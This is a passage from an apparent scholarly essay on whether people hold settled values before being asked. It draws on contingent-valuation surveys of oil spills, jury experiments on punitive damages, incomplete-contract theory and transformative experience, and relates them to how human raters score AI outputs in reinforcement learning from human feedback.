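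*Contingent Valuation Surveys* disputes their further claim that few scope tests with independent samples existed outside the work of Exxon's researchers and Kahneman, and identifies more than 30. The number of tests alone doesn't show how strongly values respond to scope, and in 2010 Boyle still thought it difficult to establish that they do. By then, researchers had turned to choice experiments, in which each person compares several versions of a good. Answers in these experiments respond more to quantity than contingent valuation answers do, but Boyle cites evidence that they may overstate payments by more.

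By 2012 Hausman had given up on the method. *Contingent Valuation* (Hausman 2012) lists three lasting problems: the overstatement of hypothetical payments, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up, and embedding, which he thought the hardest to solve. He believed respondents often have no stable preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". He concluded that contingent valuation should have no weight in public decisions until researchers solve these problems. He proposed instead that experts work out how much habitat would have to be restored to make up for the damage, and that Congress decide what to spend.

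In the same exchange, Carson defended the method by arguing that without it a court would be left with only the direct losses. An estimate that Hausman himself had co-written put the direct loss from canceled recreation in Prince William Sound at $4 million, about a seven-hundredth of the figure from Alaska's survey. If passive use isn't counted, a company can ruin a remote wilderness and pay almost nothing in damages. Carson and colleagues also argue that restoration doesn't avoid the need for valuation. If a spill empties a beach of seabirds for five years, deciding how many acres of new marsh would make up for it requires some idea of how much people value the birds and the marsh.

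This is a strong argument for counting passive-use losses, but it doesn't show that a survey can measure them. Hausman's evidence also doesn't justify a weight of zero in every case. A survey may be a poor guide to whether a loss is worth $3 billion or $7 billion and still be good evidence that it is worth more than $4 million. Haab, Interis and colleagues answered Hausman's criticisms one year later in *From Hopeless to Curious* (2013). They said they wanted to show that the debate was still open, not that their side had won.

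Government agencies went on using the method. After the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010 and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history, NOAA commissioned a new survey. *Putting a Value on Injuries to Natural Assets* (Bishop et al., 2017) reported the result. Kerry Smith, a co-author, said in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Value of damage caused by BP oil spill* (2017) that households would pay a total of $17.2 billion to prevent another such spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Bishop's own university wrote in *Putting a value on natural assets* (2017) that the survey had answered criticisms of earlier ones. The researchers had long experience of those criticisms, and several had worked on one side or the other of the Exxon dispute. But most respondents had probably never put a price on the Gulf before the interview, a basic difficulty that better wording and sampling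 can't remove. *Contemporary guidance for stated preference studies* has since updated the panel's rules to reflect two decades of further research.

### Building a value deliberately

Hausman concluded that governments should ignore the surveys because respondents invent their answers. Twenty years earlier, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had started from much the same premise but argued that, since a survey constructs a dollar value anyway, researchers should construct it openly and well.

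They set five requirements for doing so. The method should cover all the things people care about in a place. It should give people few reasons to refuse to answer. In one study of air quality, 35 percent of respondents refused to name a payment or said zero, even though they valued cleaner air highly on other scales. The method should leave out considerations that the law treats as irrelevant, such as anger at the polluter. It should leave scientific facts to experts, so that respondents only supply values. And it should have respondents judge how valuable the loss is, without asking the victims to pay for it. In Alaska's survey, 18 percent of respondents protested, unprompted, that Exxon or the oil companies should pay for the escort ships.

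To meet these requirements, Gregory and colleagues proposed borrowing from decision analysis, a set of techniques for breaking hard choices into parts. Their example is a pollutant in Lake Michigan. The work has four steps:

1. List what matters. Experts describe the damage, and between three and ten small groups of affected people, from environmentalists to local businesses, say which parts of it they care about. Dead fish, for instance, might matter for scenery, genetic diversity and jobs.
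2. Score and weigh the parts. Each kind of harm gets a scale from 0 to 100, and people say how much a full swing on one scale matters compared with a full swing on another. The analyst checks their answers for consistency.
3. Add up and convert to dollars. A harm with a known market cost, such as a fishery's lost catch, gives the exchange rate for the rest.
4. Vary the inputs. The analyst changes the scores and weights to find out which of them the total depends on.

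For example, suppose a group says that a full swing in genetic diversity matters twice as much as one in scenery, and that scenery matters four times as much as commerce. To be consistent, it must also say that genetic diversity matters eight times as much as commerce. If the pollutant does 5 points of harm to genetic diversity, 50 to scenery and 20 to commerce, the total is 8 × 5 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 20 = 260 points. If the 20 points of commercial harm cost $2 million, each point is worth $100,000 and the whole loss is $26 million.

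Suppose the group had said that scenery matters six times as much as commerce, but had given the same answers otherwise. Genetic diversity would then count 12 times as much as commerce, the total would be 380 points, and the loss would be $38 million. Both sets of answers pass every consistency check. Many people probably could not say whether scenery matters four times as much or six, and for them the procedure has no single right answer.

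### What "better" can mean without a value to match

Gregory and colleagues accept that any method, including theirs, affects the values it elicits. They therefore judge a valuation by how people arrived at it, which gives them a basis for preferring some constructions to others. A total is worse by the respondents' own standards if it rests on a false belief about the fish or leaves out something they would have mentioned if asked. Gregory and colleagues assume that people already have strong feelings and values about nature and lack only the dollar figure. The parts of a valuation can then be compared with those existing values, even if there is no existing figure to compare with the total.

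Gregory and colleagues expect their procedure to reduce insensitivity to quantity, because each person scores 2,000 dead fish and 4,000 dead fish on the same scale and is unlikely to give both the same score. But the NOAA panel refused to let surveys pass the scope test this way, because showing one person several sizes of damage forces the answers to differ. The scores may still be useful, but higher scores for more fish are not evidence that anyone valued the fish by number before being asked.

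The analyst may also return to groups whose totals differ and explore whether small changes, acceptable to each group, would bring the totals closer together. This could help settle a dispute, but the resulting agreement would not show that the groups had valued the lake alike before they met the analyst. When the procedure's designers proposed it, they knew of no case in which anyone had used it to price environmental damage.

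Payne and colleagues make the standard depend on what the valuation is for. Their building code lists faults that can arise while people construct a preference, gives guidelines for reducing them, and distinguishes design from prediction. A pollster predicting a referendum should leave voters' haste and anger at the oil company in place, because voters will bring both to the ballot. An agency designing a cleanup policy has reason to remove them. The same respondent could properly end up with two different values, one for each purpose.

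A structured procedure could help the annotator who must rate the letter written in a dead woman's voice. The annotator could score its comfort, honesty and likeness separately, using a list that bereaved people had helped draw up, instead of giving a single 5. But adding the scores is legitimate only if the value of each feature doesn't depend on the others, and a close likeness may be welcome in a plainly labeled letter but disturbing in one that seems to come from her. Gregory and colleagues would have the analyst check for such dependence and treat it as a possible sign that the list is missing something. People around a lake with dead fish can usually say what is missing, but bereaved people might not know until some of them had received such a letter.

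## Jurors who agree on a rating scale and disagree in dollars

American juries setting punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation, face much the same task as the people who put a price on seabirds. A juror may be sure that a company behaved terribly and still have no idea whether that calls for $100,000 or $10 million. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that jurors and survey respondents both use dollars to express an attitude, and that their answers are a poor guide to economic preferences.

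### The same cases, rated and priced

Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tested whether people who agree about a company's conduct also agree about the award. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) describe the same study for lawyers in *Assessing Punitive Damages*. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and asked each to judge ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. The size of the company varied, as did the severity of the injury in four cases, which made 28 versions. In every version, the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation.

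One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, from 0 to 6. A second group rated how severely it should be punished, also from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages, with no upper limit.

Men and women, rich and poor, young and old, and white, Black and Hispanic participants ranked the cases in almost the same order. Every correlation between groups' average punishment ratings was above 0.96. Women were slightly more severe than men, by 0.37 points on the punishment scale.

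Averages over hundreds of people can hide a lot of disagreement, and a jury has only 12 members, so the researchers simulated juries. For each version of a case, they drew 12 answers at random and took the median as the verdict. They then drew new juries for all 28 versions and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched.

| What jurors gave | Correlation between sets of 12-person juries | Correlation between sets of 30-person juries |
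|---|---|---|
| Outrage rating | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment rating | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollar award | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In the case with the highest punishment ratings, the typical simulated jury awarded $2 million, but the 95 percent range ran from $500,000 to $15 million.

The dollar awards were noisy, but they varied with company size. They averaged about $1,010,000 against large companies and $526,000 against medium-sized ones, although company size had no significant effect on either kind of rating. Participants seem to have reasoned, sensibly, that it takes more money to hurt a bigger company.

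### A scale with no top and no reference value

Psychologists had seen this pattern before in experiments where people rate the loudness of sounds using any numbers they like. The experimenter usually sets a reference value, called a modulus, by telling everyone to call a certain sound a 5. Without one, each listener makes up their own. One may call two sounds 200 and 500 while another calls them 10 and 25. Both report that the second sound is two and a half times as loud as the first, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

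Sunstein and colleagues think punitive damages work the same way. Only zero dollars has a clear meaning, so each juror needs a private rate for converting outrage into money. The 0-to-6 scales have a fixed top and a verbal label at each end, which leaves much less room for private conversions.

Suppose three jurors all rate a mild case 2 and a serious case 4, but convert their ratings differently:

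| Juror | Dollars per rating point | Mild case | Serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $50,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Ben | $150,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Carla | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

Their median award in the serious case is $600,000. Replacing Ben with someone who converts like Carla would raise it to $2 million, and replacing him with someone who converts like Ana would lower it to $200,000. Now suppose everyone in a population gives the case a 4, and a third of them convert like each of these three jurors. About 26 percent of randomly chosen three-person juries would award $200,000, and another 26 percent $2 million. With 12 jurors, each of those figures falls to about 7 percent, and 65 percent of juries would award $600,000.

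The awards can also put the cases in the wrong order. Three jurors like Carla would award $1 million in the mild case, and three like Ana would award $200,000 in the serious one, though all six agree about which company behaved worse.

The experiment can't fully rule out that the real jurors had a definite punishment in mind, and so a valuation, but didn't know enough about corporate finance to convert it into dollars. But in other experiments that Sunstein and colleagues cite, jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more, even though a plaintiff's demand is poor evidence of how much it takes to hurt a company. It seems more likely that jurors had no figure of their own and used the plaintiff's.

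### Converting the ratings for them

If people are good at rating and bad at pricing, a court could ask jurors for ratings and convert them into dollars with a single formula. Sunstein and colleagues fitted such a formula to their data, separately for medium-sized and large companies. They compared its results with the median award of everyone who had priced the case, which they took to represent the community's view. In 25 of the 28 case versions, juries that gave ratings came closer to this figure than juries that named dollar amounts, and in the median version their error was less than half as large. For one case with a community median of $1 million, using ratings cut the typical error from about $913,000 to $402,000.

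The researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same participants, which makes it look somewhat better than it would on new ones. More seriously, if each person's award rests on an arbitrary conversion, so does the median of all the awards. A larger sample makes the median more stable but gives no reason to think it is right. Sunstein and colleagues recognize this, and propose the formula if the legal system's main problem is thought to be unpredictability. If the concern is that jurors can't sensibly turn moral judgments into dollars at all, they suggest that judges or administrators set the amounts.

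Another remedy is to give jurors a reference value. Sunstein and colleagues cite an experiment by Michael Saks and others in which telling people about awards for similar injuries greatly reduced the variation in their awards for pain and suffering. McMichael (2022) proposes basing total damages for death or injury on the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. Either approach would make awards more uniform, but the dollar figure would come from outside the jurors.

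### What discussion does

The simulated jurors never met, but Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) found in *Deliberating about Dollars* that discussion made dollar awards even less predictable. Discussion also pushed awards upwards, which they attribute to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes arguments for a higher award more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When juries gave punishment ratings instead, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

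Members of a jury have to agree on an amount, so discussion brings together the ways they convert ratings into dollars, but another jury may settle on a very different amount. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, a later article by the same researchers and Ilana Ritov (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues 2001), reports that mock juries considering the same case sometimes made awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that its members had a shared figure to discover. The same was true when students bid in groups for the chance to be paid to hear a noise.

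### A case judged beside one of another kind

*Predictably Incoherent Judgments* also found that the agreement on ratings has limits. Most people call an eagle large and a cabin small, though they know the cabin is bigger, because they judge the eagle against other birds and the cabin against other buildings. The researchers suspected that people judge wrongdoing the same way, comparing a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries.

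They tested this on 1,035 people from Travis County, using pairs of cases in which one involved a physical injury and the other a financial loss. In one pair, the injury case involved a child hospitalized after a childproof cap failed, and the financial case involved a company that sold repainted cars as new. Each person judged one case alone, then compared the other with it and judged that one too. Averaged over three pairs, the median award for an injury was $1 million when people judged it alone and $2.25 million when they judged it beside a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

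People who rated the cases from 0 to 8 showed the same pattern, so the problem is not specific to dollars. Seeing a financial case apparently reminded them that injuries are a worse kind of harm, which they had not considered when comparing injuries only with each other. A scale with a fixed top gives people a shared range, but they still decide what kinds of cases the range covers.

Jurors may share an ordering only within one kind of harm. Sunstein and colleagues report less agreement when people rank cases of different kinds, such as a personal injury and damage to the environment. They quote Justice Stephen Breyer, who said the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines never ranked all crimes by how much punishment they deserve because it couldn't. He suggested that anyone who doubted this ask their friends to try it and see whether the lists matched.

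### Real trials and the Exxon Valdez

Mock jurors read a short summary, while real jurors hear witnesses, lawyers on both sides and a judge's instructions. Studies have found real awards to be more predictable. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Goerdt and colleagues (1997) found a strong correlation between compensatory and punitive damages in a year of jury trials from 45 large American counties, and again in 25 years of awards from California and Cook County, Illinois.

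Sunstein and colleagues see no conflict with their own results. They accept that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but point out that defendants pay in dollars. On a logarithmic scale, the step from $200,000 to $2 million equals the step from $2 million to $20 million, so a prediction can be close on that scale and still be off by millions of dollars. Eisenberg and colleagues also compared cases with different amounts of compensation, which jurors may use as a reference value. In the experiment, compensation was always $200,000, so it could not help jurors distinguish more serious cases from less serious ones.

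The largest punitive awards look less predictable. *Punitive Damages*, an analysis in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, identified 63 awards of $100 million or more, 95 percent of them by juries, and found no significant correlation between these jury awards and compensatory damages. But excluding smaller awards would tend to weaken any correlation.

Courts almost never try the same case twice, so records of real awards can't show directly what a second jury would have done. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008) mentions a near repeat in Alabama. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages to a man whose new BMW had been repainted without his knowledge, while another jury awarded none in a case with very similar facts.

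In *Exxon*, the Court reviewed $2.5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. It said the main problem with such awards was their "stark unpredictability" rather than their typical size. In one large set of state trials, the median jury award of punitive damages was 0.62 times the compensation, but the mean was 2.90 times and the standard deviation 13.81. The Court doubted that better instructions would help. It ruled that in maritime cases like this one, punitive damages should not exceed compensation, which cut the award to $507.5 million.

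The Court reached this view without the experiments. It listed several of them in a footnote, including those on outrage and deliberation, but declined to rely on them because Exxon had helped fund the research. Sunstein and colleagues had acknowledged Exxon's support and said the company was not responsible for their conclusions. The funding is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain why the same jurors agreed so well on ratings and so poorly on dollar amounts.

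The Court had taken its figures from an article by Theodore Eisenberg and others, some of whom objected to how the Court used them. In *Variability in Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010) argue that the high and variable ratio is an artifact and that their findings don't support the Court's concern about unpredictability. Ratios can mislead. A jury that adds $100,000 in punitive damages to $1,000 in compensation produces a ratio of 100, even if $100,000 is a normal punishment for what the defendant did.

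The Court based its limit on past verdicts. It assumed that most of them reflected reasonable judgments about the right penalty, and set the limit somewhat above the median ratio of about 0.65. If jurors convert their ratings into dollars arbitrarily, that median shows what juries typically award, but not how much punishment anyone thought was right before having to name a sum.

### An ordering without a quantity

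The jurors had never seen these cases, yet separate sets of 12 strangers ranked them in much the same way. This is better evidence that people already had valuations than one person's consistency would be, because strangers cannot be repeating an answer they remember from each other. They might all have responded to the same cues in the summaries, but the cues probably affected them similarly because they already held similar views about recklessness and harm. People can therefore have a valuation that determines which of two things is worse, but not how much worse it is or what either is worth in dollars. The evidence covers injuries caused by products, and it concerns averages and medians, since individuals still disagreed.

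An ordering is enough for some purposes, such as when a developer only wants to find which of several drafts people rank first. But reinforcement learning from human feedback usually trains a model to raise its average reward, which depends on the distances between scores.

Suppose annotators agree that output C is better than B, and B better than A. One reward model scores A, B and C as 1, 4 and 5, and another scores them as 1, 2 and 5. Both match the annotators' ordering. Now compare a chatbot that always produces B with one that produces A half the time and C half the time. The chatbot that mixes A and C averages 3 under both reward models. The one that always produces B scores 4 under the first model and 2 under the second, so the two models would push training in opposite directions. If the annotators' values don't determine how much better B is than A, they don't make either reward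 model the right one.

Scores learned from choices have distances between them, but those distances may measure the wrong thing. If 99 percent of annotators prefer a letter without a typo to the same letter with one, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.60. If 75 percent prefer an honest letter to a deceptive one, the gap is about 1.10. The typo counts for about four times as much as the deception because the gap reflects how reliably annotators choose one letter over the other, not how much the difference matters to them.

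Combining ratings of different kinds of output adds the problem of the eagle and the cabin. A 6 for a birthday poem and a 6 for medical advice may each mean "very good for its kind", but a reward model trained on both treats them as equally valuable. The letter written in a dead woman's voice has no settled category. An annotator who compares it with letters of condolence might find it unusually moving and give it a 6, while one who compares it with forged letters might give it a 2. The two could agree about every condolence letter and every forgery they had read and still disagree about this letter, because they put it in different categories.

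## Contracts over goods that nobody can yet describe

A company that commissions research may have to agree on terms for an invention before anyone knows what the invention will be. Economists often argue that real contracts leave so much out because people can't write terms about things they can't describe. In the late 1990s Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that this explanation fails for the rational people in economists' own models. Their argument shows what people need to know about the value of an unprecedented good to bargain over it sensibly.

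### Only the payoffs matter

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) assumes that people care about a good's features only because they affect payoffs, meaning what each outcome is worth to them. A contract can therefore refer to payoffs and leave the physical details until the good exists. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) informally states the result, which economists call the irrelevance theorem. If the parties can assign probabilities to their possible future payoffs, they can write a contract that leaves them no worse off than if they could have described every possible physical state in advance.

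*Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) gives the example of a client who hires a researcher to invent a technique that neither can describe yet. They fix a price in advance and rule out any later deal. Once the work is done, the researcher will describe a technique, and the client will either accept it at that price or refuse it and pay nothing. If a useful technique is worth $1 million to her and the price is $600,000, she will accept a useful technique and refuse a useless one. The researcher therefore earns the money only by producing what she wanted, even though the contract doesn't say what that is.

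The theorem has exceptions, because a description can be useful as evidence. In one of Maskin and Tirole's examples, a worker makes a widget that turns out blue if he works hard and red if he doesn't. The buyer doesn't care about the color, but if they had both foreseen this link, they could have agreed that she would pay only for a blue widget. Otherwise they have to tie his pay to the widget's quality, which depends partly on luck, so he bears a risk he would rather avoid. Maskin and Tirole say that descriptions almost never provide such evidence in economists' models of incomplete contracts.

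### Announce, challenge, choose

Tirole's contract works because a useful technique has a known value. If the value can vary, the parties need a way to establish it after the good exists. Maskin describes one for a seller who spends money on research to make the good more valuable and a buyer who spends money on an input that makes it cheaper to produce. When the time comes to trade, both know what the good is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller to produce, but no court can check either figure. They have agreed in advance to the following steps:

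1. The buyer announces a value and the seller announces a cost. Either of them may lie.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's value. If he does, she pays him a fine, f, and he offers her a choice of two bundles. Each bundle consists of a payment and either the good or no good. He must design them so that a buyer with the announced value would prefer the first.
3. If she takes the second bundle, she has shown that her announcement was false, and the challenge succeeds. If she takes the first, the challenge fails and he pays a fine of 2f to a third party. In both cases she gets the bundle she chose, and the contract ends.
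4. If the seller doesn't challenge, the buyer may challenge his cost in the same way.
5. If neither challenges, the seller delivers the good. The price is the announced value plus the announced cost plus a constant, k, which they set when they signed.

Suppose the good is worth 10 to the buyer and costs 4 to produce, and k is −6.5. If both tell the truth, the price is 10 + 4 − 6.5 = 7.5. If the buyer instead announces a value of 8, the price falls to 5.5, but the seller can then challenge her with a choice between no trade and the good at a price of 9. A buyer who valued the good at 8 would choose no trade, but this buyer gains 1 by taking the good, which exposes the lie and costs her the fine. If she announces 10, the seller can't design a pair of bundles to catch her, and a failed challenge would leave him with a net loss of f. She therefore does best to tell the truth.

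The price formula also gives both of them a reason to invest. After paying the production cost, the seller keeps the good's value plus k, so he gains the full benefit of any research that makes the good more valuable. The buyer gains the full benefit of any input that lowers the cost, because the price falls by the same amount. Each therefore invests as much as a complete contract would have required.

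One objection is that the parties might cancel the contract just before the seller pays 2f to an outsider, and split the money. The buyer could then profit by making a valid challenge fail. Maskin therefore replaces the fine with a coin toss in which the seller either pays the buyer a large sum or receives the same sum from her. If the seller dislikes risk, the toss can be as harsh a punishment as a fine, but the buyer gains nothing from it on average. Maskin wants to establish what rational people could achieve without being able to describe the good, and doesn't suggest that real contracts look like this.

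### A forecast and a settled value

The mechanism requires the buyer to have a probabilistic forecast of what the good might be worth to her when she signs, and a settled value for it once it exists. The seller must also know that settled value. A person can have a settled value for something without having been able to forecast it. For example, someone trying an unfamiliar cuisine may have no idea whether they will like a dish but be quite sure after one bite.

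Maskin concedes that it may be "too much to expect that agents can make these forecasts in reality". Tirole argues that rational people can always foresee the payoffs, so contingencies are never truly unforeseen for them and are "at worst" indescribable. But he also says that when he agreed to give the lecture behind his own paper, he had not thought through what it would be like. He and Maskin conclude that economists need a theory of imperfect rationality to explain why contracts are incomplete.

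They make no similar concession about the settled value, and simply assume that both parties know it by the time of trade. This assumption matters more to the question of whether people have valuations before anyone asks.

People who rate AI outputs after seeing them don't need to have forecast them. The annotator need not have imagined a letter in a dead woman's voice, and the company using RLHF need not have listed one among its model's possible outputs. But the annotator still needs a settled value for the letter after seeing it. The seller can also challenge a buyer's false answer, knowing what the good is worth to the buyer, whereas nobody can challenge the annotator's rating of 5 because nobody else knows what the letter is worth to the annotator.

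### An honest buyer who fails the test

Maskin doesn't consider what would happen if the buyer's value depended on how she was asked. In an invented example, a buyer examines the finished good, thinks carefully, and honestly announces that it is worth 10 to her. But when she has to choose between the good and money, she acts as if it were worth 8, much as many gamblers put a high price on a long shot and then chose against it. The seller, who has noticed this, challenges her and offers her the good at 9 or no trade. A buyer with a value of 10 would take the good, but she declines, so the challenge succeeds and she pays the fine for lying.

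The buyer is penalized because her announcement and her choice differ, even though she did not lie and the seller did not misjudge her. The mechanism is designed on the assumption that both reflect a single value. A buyer who knew her own habits would have announced 8 and avoided the penalty. The mechanism would then run smoothly, but the parties would be trading on the value implied by her choices rather than the one she thinks is right.

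Random inconsistency would do less harm. Suppose the buyer values the good at 10 but sometimes declines it at 9 by accident. The seller collects f each time he challenges her and pays 2f if she then accepts the good. If the fines are so large that he can ignore the trade itself, challenging her loses him money on average as long as she accepts more than half the time. The mechanism can therefore still work despite some noise, but not when there is a steady gap between the values people name and the values they act on, which is what the gambling experiments found.

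A defender of the theorem could reply that the contract should define value as the answer to one fixed question, such as the highest price at which the buyer would choose the good over no trade. Economists usually define a person's utility by their choices, so this definition isn't arbitrary. It implies that the good was worth 8 to the buyer all along, and that she was wrong about her own valuation when she said 10.

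The fixed question makes the mechanism consistent, but it can also change what the seller produces. Suppose further research would cost 1 and would raise the buyer's announced value from 10 to 12, but the value implied by her choices only from 8 to 8.5. The research is worth doing only by the first measure. The parties have to pick a measure when they sign, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing because it assumes that both measures give the same result.

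The question must also have the same answer whatever prices the seller uses in his challenge. In Alaska's survey, people were more willing to pay $60 if they heard that price first than if they had started from $30. If a buyer's highest price shifts like this, a seller who chooses what to offer may be able to challenge her successfully even if she announces her value honestly. The parties could prevent this by having a computer draw the price and by fixing the wording and order of the questions. A detailed enough procedure will always produce a number, but the more that number depends on the procedure, the more the seller gains from making something that does well under it, whether or not the buyer is glad to have it.

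None of this matters much if the buyer is a firm that wants a machine part for the profit it will bring. The firm can calculate the part's value in money, so if its announcement differs from its choice, at least one of them is a mistake. Many contracts that interest economists are of this kind. The theorem is less secure when the payoff is someone's own enjoyment, comfort or distress.

### A revolution that nobody thought about

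Decision theorists have worked mainly on the forecast. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveys their attempts to describe how people choose when some possibilities haven't occurred to them. Mentioning a possibility can change someone's decision if they had overlooked it, but not if they had ruled it out. Even a tautology such as "there might or might not be a revolution" can have this effect.

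In the survey's main example, a person can spend some money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. The results depend on whether it rains and whether Haiti has a revolution:

| Use of the money | Rain only | Rain and revolution | Revolution only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Savings | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Investment in Haiti | 10 | −100 | −100 | 10 |

Someone who thinks only about the weather can work out what the umbrella and the savings are worth, because a revolution would not change their value. The investment is harder to value, because its worth in the rain also depends on whether there is a revolution.

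One proposal is that people tacitly assume there will be no revolution and value the investment at 10. If rain is as likely as not, the umbrella is worth 5.5 on average and saving is worth 4, so they invest. With even a 5 percent chance of revolution, the investment would be worth only 4.5, and the umbrella would be the better choice. The drawback is that people who make this tacit assumption often behave exactly like people who gave the revolution a probability of zero.

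Paolo Ghirardato proposed instead that people see the investment as leading to either −100 or 10, and weigh the worst result against the best according to how pessimistic they are. A weight of only one-tenth on the worst result brings the value down to −1. But this requires people to foresee the loss of 100 without foreseeing the revolution that would cause it. Dekel and colleagues also object that, under this theory, an observer cannot work out from people's choices which results they have in mind.

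David Kreps looked for evidence of unforeseen contingencies in people's desire to keep their options open. A person who thought she had foreseen everything could decide today what to do in each case. One who suspects that she has missed something will want to leave some decisions for later. In a simple version of Kreps's model, she values a menu of options, M, as follows:

V(M) = Σ_θ max_{b in M} U(b, θ)

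Each θ is a situation that she implicitly allows for, and U(b, θ) is how good option b would be in that situation. She expects to pick the best option on the menu once she knows which situation she is in. Adding an option makes the menu more valuable only if that option would be the best in at least one situation.

A person's desire for flexibility may not reveal which future situations she is allowing for. Dekel and colleagues consider someone with three possible options who prefers longer menus and is indifferent between menus of the same length. She might be allowing for three situations, in each of which a different option is worth 1 and the others nothing. Or each situation might have a best option worth 2, a second-best worth 1 and a third worth nothing, with the order rotating from one situation to the next. The first account gives menus of one, two and three options values of 1, 2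 and 3, and the second gives them values of 3, 5 and 6, so both predict the same choices between menus. Letting the menus include lotteries makes it possible to identify the situations uniquely, but not to separate how likely each one is from how much is at stake in it.

This is awkward for the irrelevance theorem, which requires people to have probabilities for their payoffs. Dekel and colleagues think it is inappropriate to assume that people correctly anticipate the payoffs from unforeseen contingencies, though they doubt that dropping the assumption would have interesting consequences. They also wrote that economists had not yet found a clear example of behavior that unforeseen contingencies can explain but ordinary uncertainty cannot.

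Kreps's model assumes that once a person knows her situation, she will have a settled value and know which option is best. A person may also want to postpone a decision because she expects to be just as unsure later, but the model does not account for that motive.

### When the list grows

Before sailing west from Spain, Columbus could have listed many results, such as reaching India, turning back or drowning, but not the discovery of a continent he didn't know existed. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) uses his voyage to introduce a theory of how people's beliefs and preferences should change after such a discovery.

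Karni and Vierø build the possible states of the world from the actions and consequences that a person knows about. Two actions that can each have either of two consequences give four states. If the person discovers a third consequence, there are nine. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, new information rules out some possibilities, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø apply the same principle in reverse when new possibilities appear. Suppose a captain gives a 60 percent chance to a safe arrival and 40 percent to turning back, then learns of a third possibility and gives it 25 percent. The first two should fall to 45 and 30 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to two. The theory doesn't predict how much probability the new possibility gets. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out some of the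 old possibilities.

Karni and Vierø make a similar assumption about values. After a discovery, people should rank gambles over the old consequences exactly as they did before. This gives the theory some stable preferences to build on, but they don't determine what the new consequence is worth. That value comes from the preferences people have after the discovery, and the theory doesn't address whether people already held these or formed them when asked. The assumption that old values don't change also may not hold. Mock jurors awarded more for an injury when they judged it beside a case of financial loss, which suggests that even a new comparison can change how much people value something familiar.

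A later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), considers people who know that their list is incomplete. Karni and Vierø add "none of the above" to the list and call the value people assign to it the utility of the unknown. This value is high for people who are excited about what might turn up and low for people who fear it.

Suppose a captain values a safe arrival in India at 10 and drowning at 0. The familiar route around Africa offers a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of drowning, so it is worth 9. Sailing west offers a 60 percent chance of arriving, a 10 percent chance of drowning and a 30 percent chance of something he can't imagine. If he values the unknown at u, the western route is worth 6 + 0.3u. He should sail west only if u is at least 10, the value he puts on reaching India safely.

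The captain can use this number to make a consistent decision, but it would be the same whether the surprise was a continent or a new disease. It measures his attitude to being surprised, so it can't be used to predict how he will value what he finds.

### Tasting durian and having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks that people can't make such forecasts about some experiences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that people who have never tasted durian can't know what it is like, and so can't say how much they would value tasting it. Having a first child is similar but more serious, because it may also change what the parent cares about. People who try to decide whether to have one by imagining and weighing each outcome lack the information they need. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like.

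Richard Pettigrew replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that decision theory doesn't require people to know how much they will value an experience. They can treat that value as another uncertain fact and estimate it from evidence such as what parents report. Suppose the evidence suggests a 70 percent chance that someone would value being a parent at 10 and a 30 percent chance that they would value it at −5. The expected value is 5.5, which they can compare with the value of remaining childless. Maskin asks the parties to a contract for the same kind of forecast. Neither party has to imagine the good, as long as they can give probabilities for what it will be worth.

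Paul objects that people who decide this way let statistics about strangers replace their own view of their lives. A more practical difficulty with unprecedented outcomes is that the statistics don't exist. Pettigrew's method suits the expectant father choosing a stroller, who can ask people who already have one. The first person to receive a letter in a dead parent's voice has nobody to ask and can only look to more or less similar experiences. The method becomes available after a few hundred people have received such letters, although what they report may depend on how they are asked.

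An outcome can also change what a person cares about. If someone would regret having a child by their present values but be glad of it by the values they would have as a parent, predicting both reactions doesn't settle which should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Two people with identical forecasts can then reach opposite decisions because they weight those selves differently.

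Paul's argument also qualifies the claim that rating an AI output after it appears means nobody has to forecast its value. The annotator has read the letter but has not received it as a grieving son would. If the rating is supposed to reflect what the letter would be worth to the son, the annotator still has to predict an experience that neither of them has had.

### Rewards as contracts

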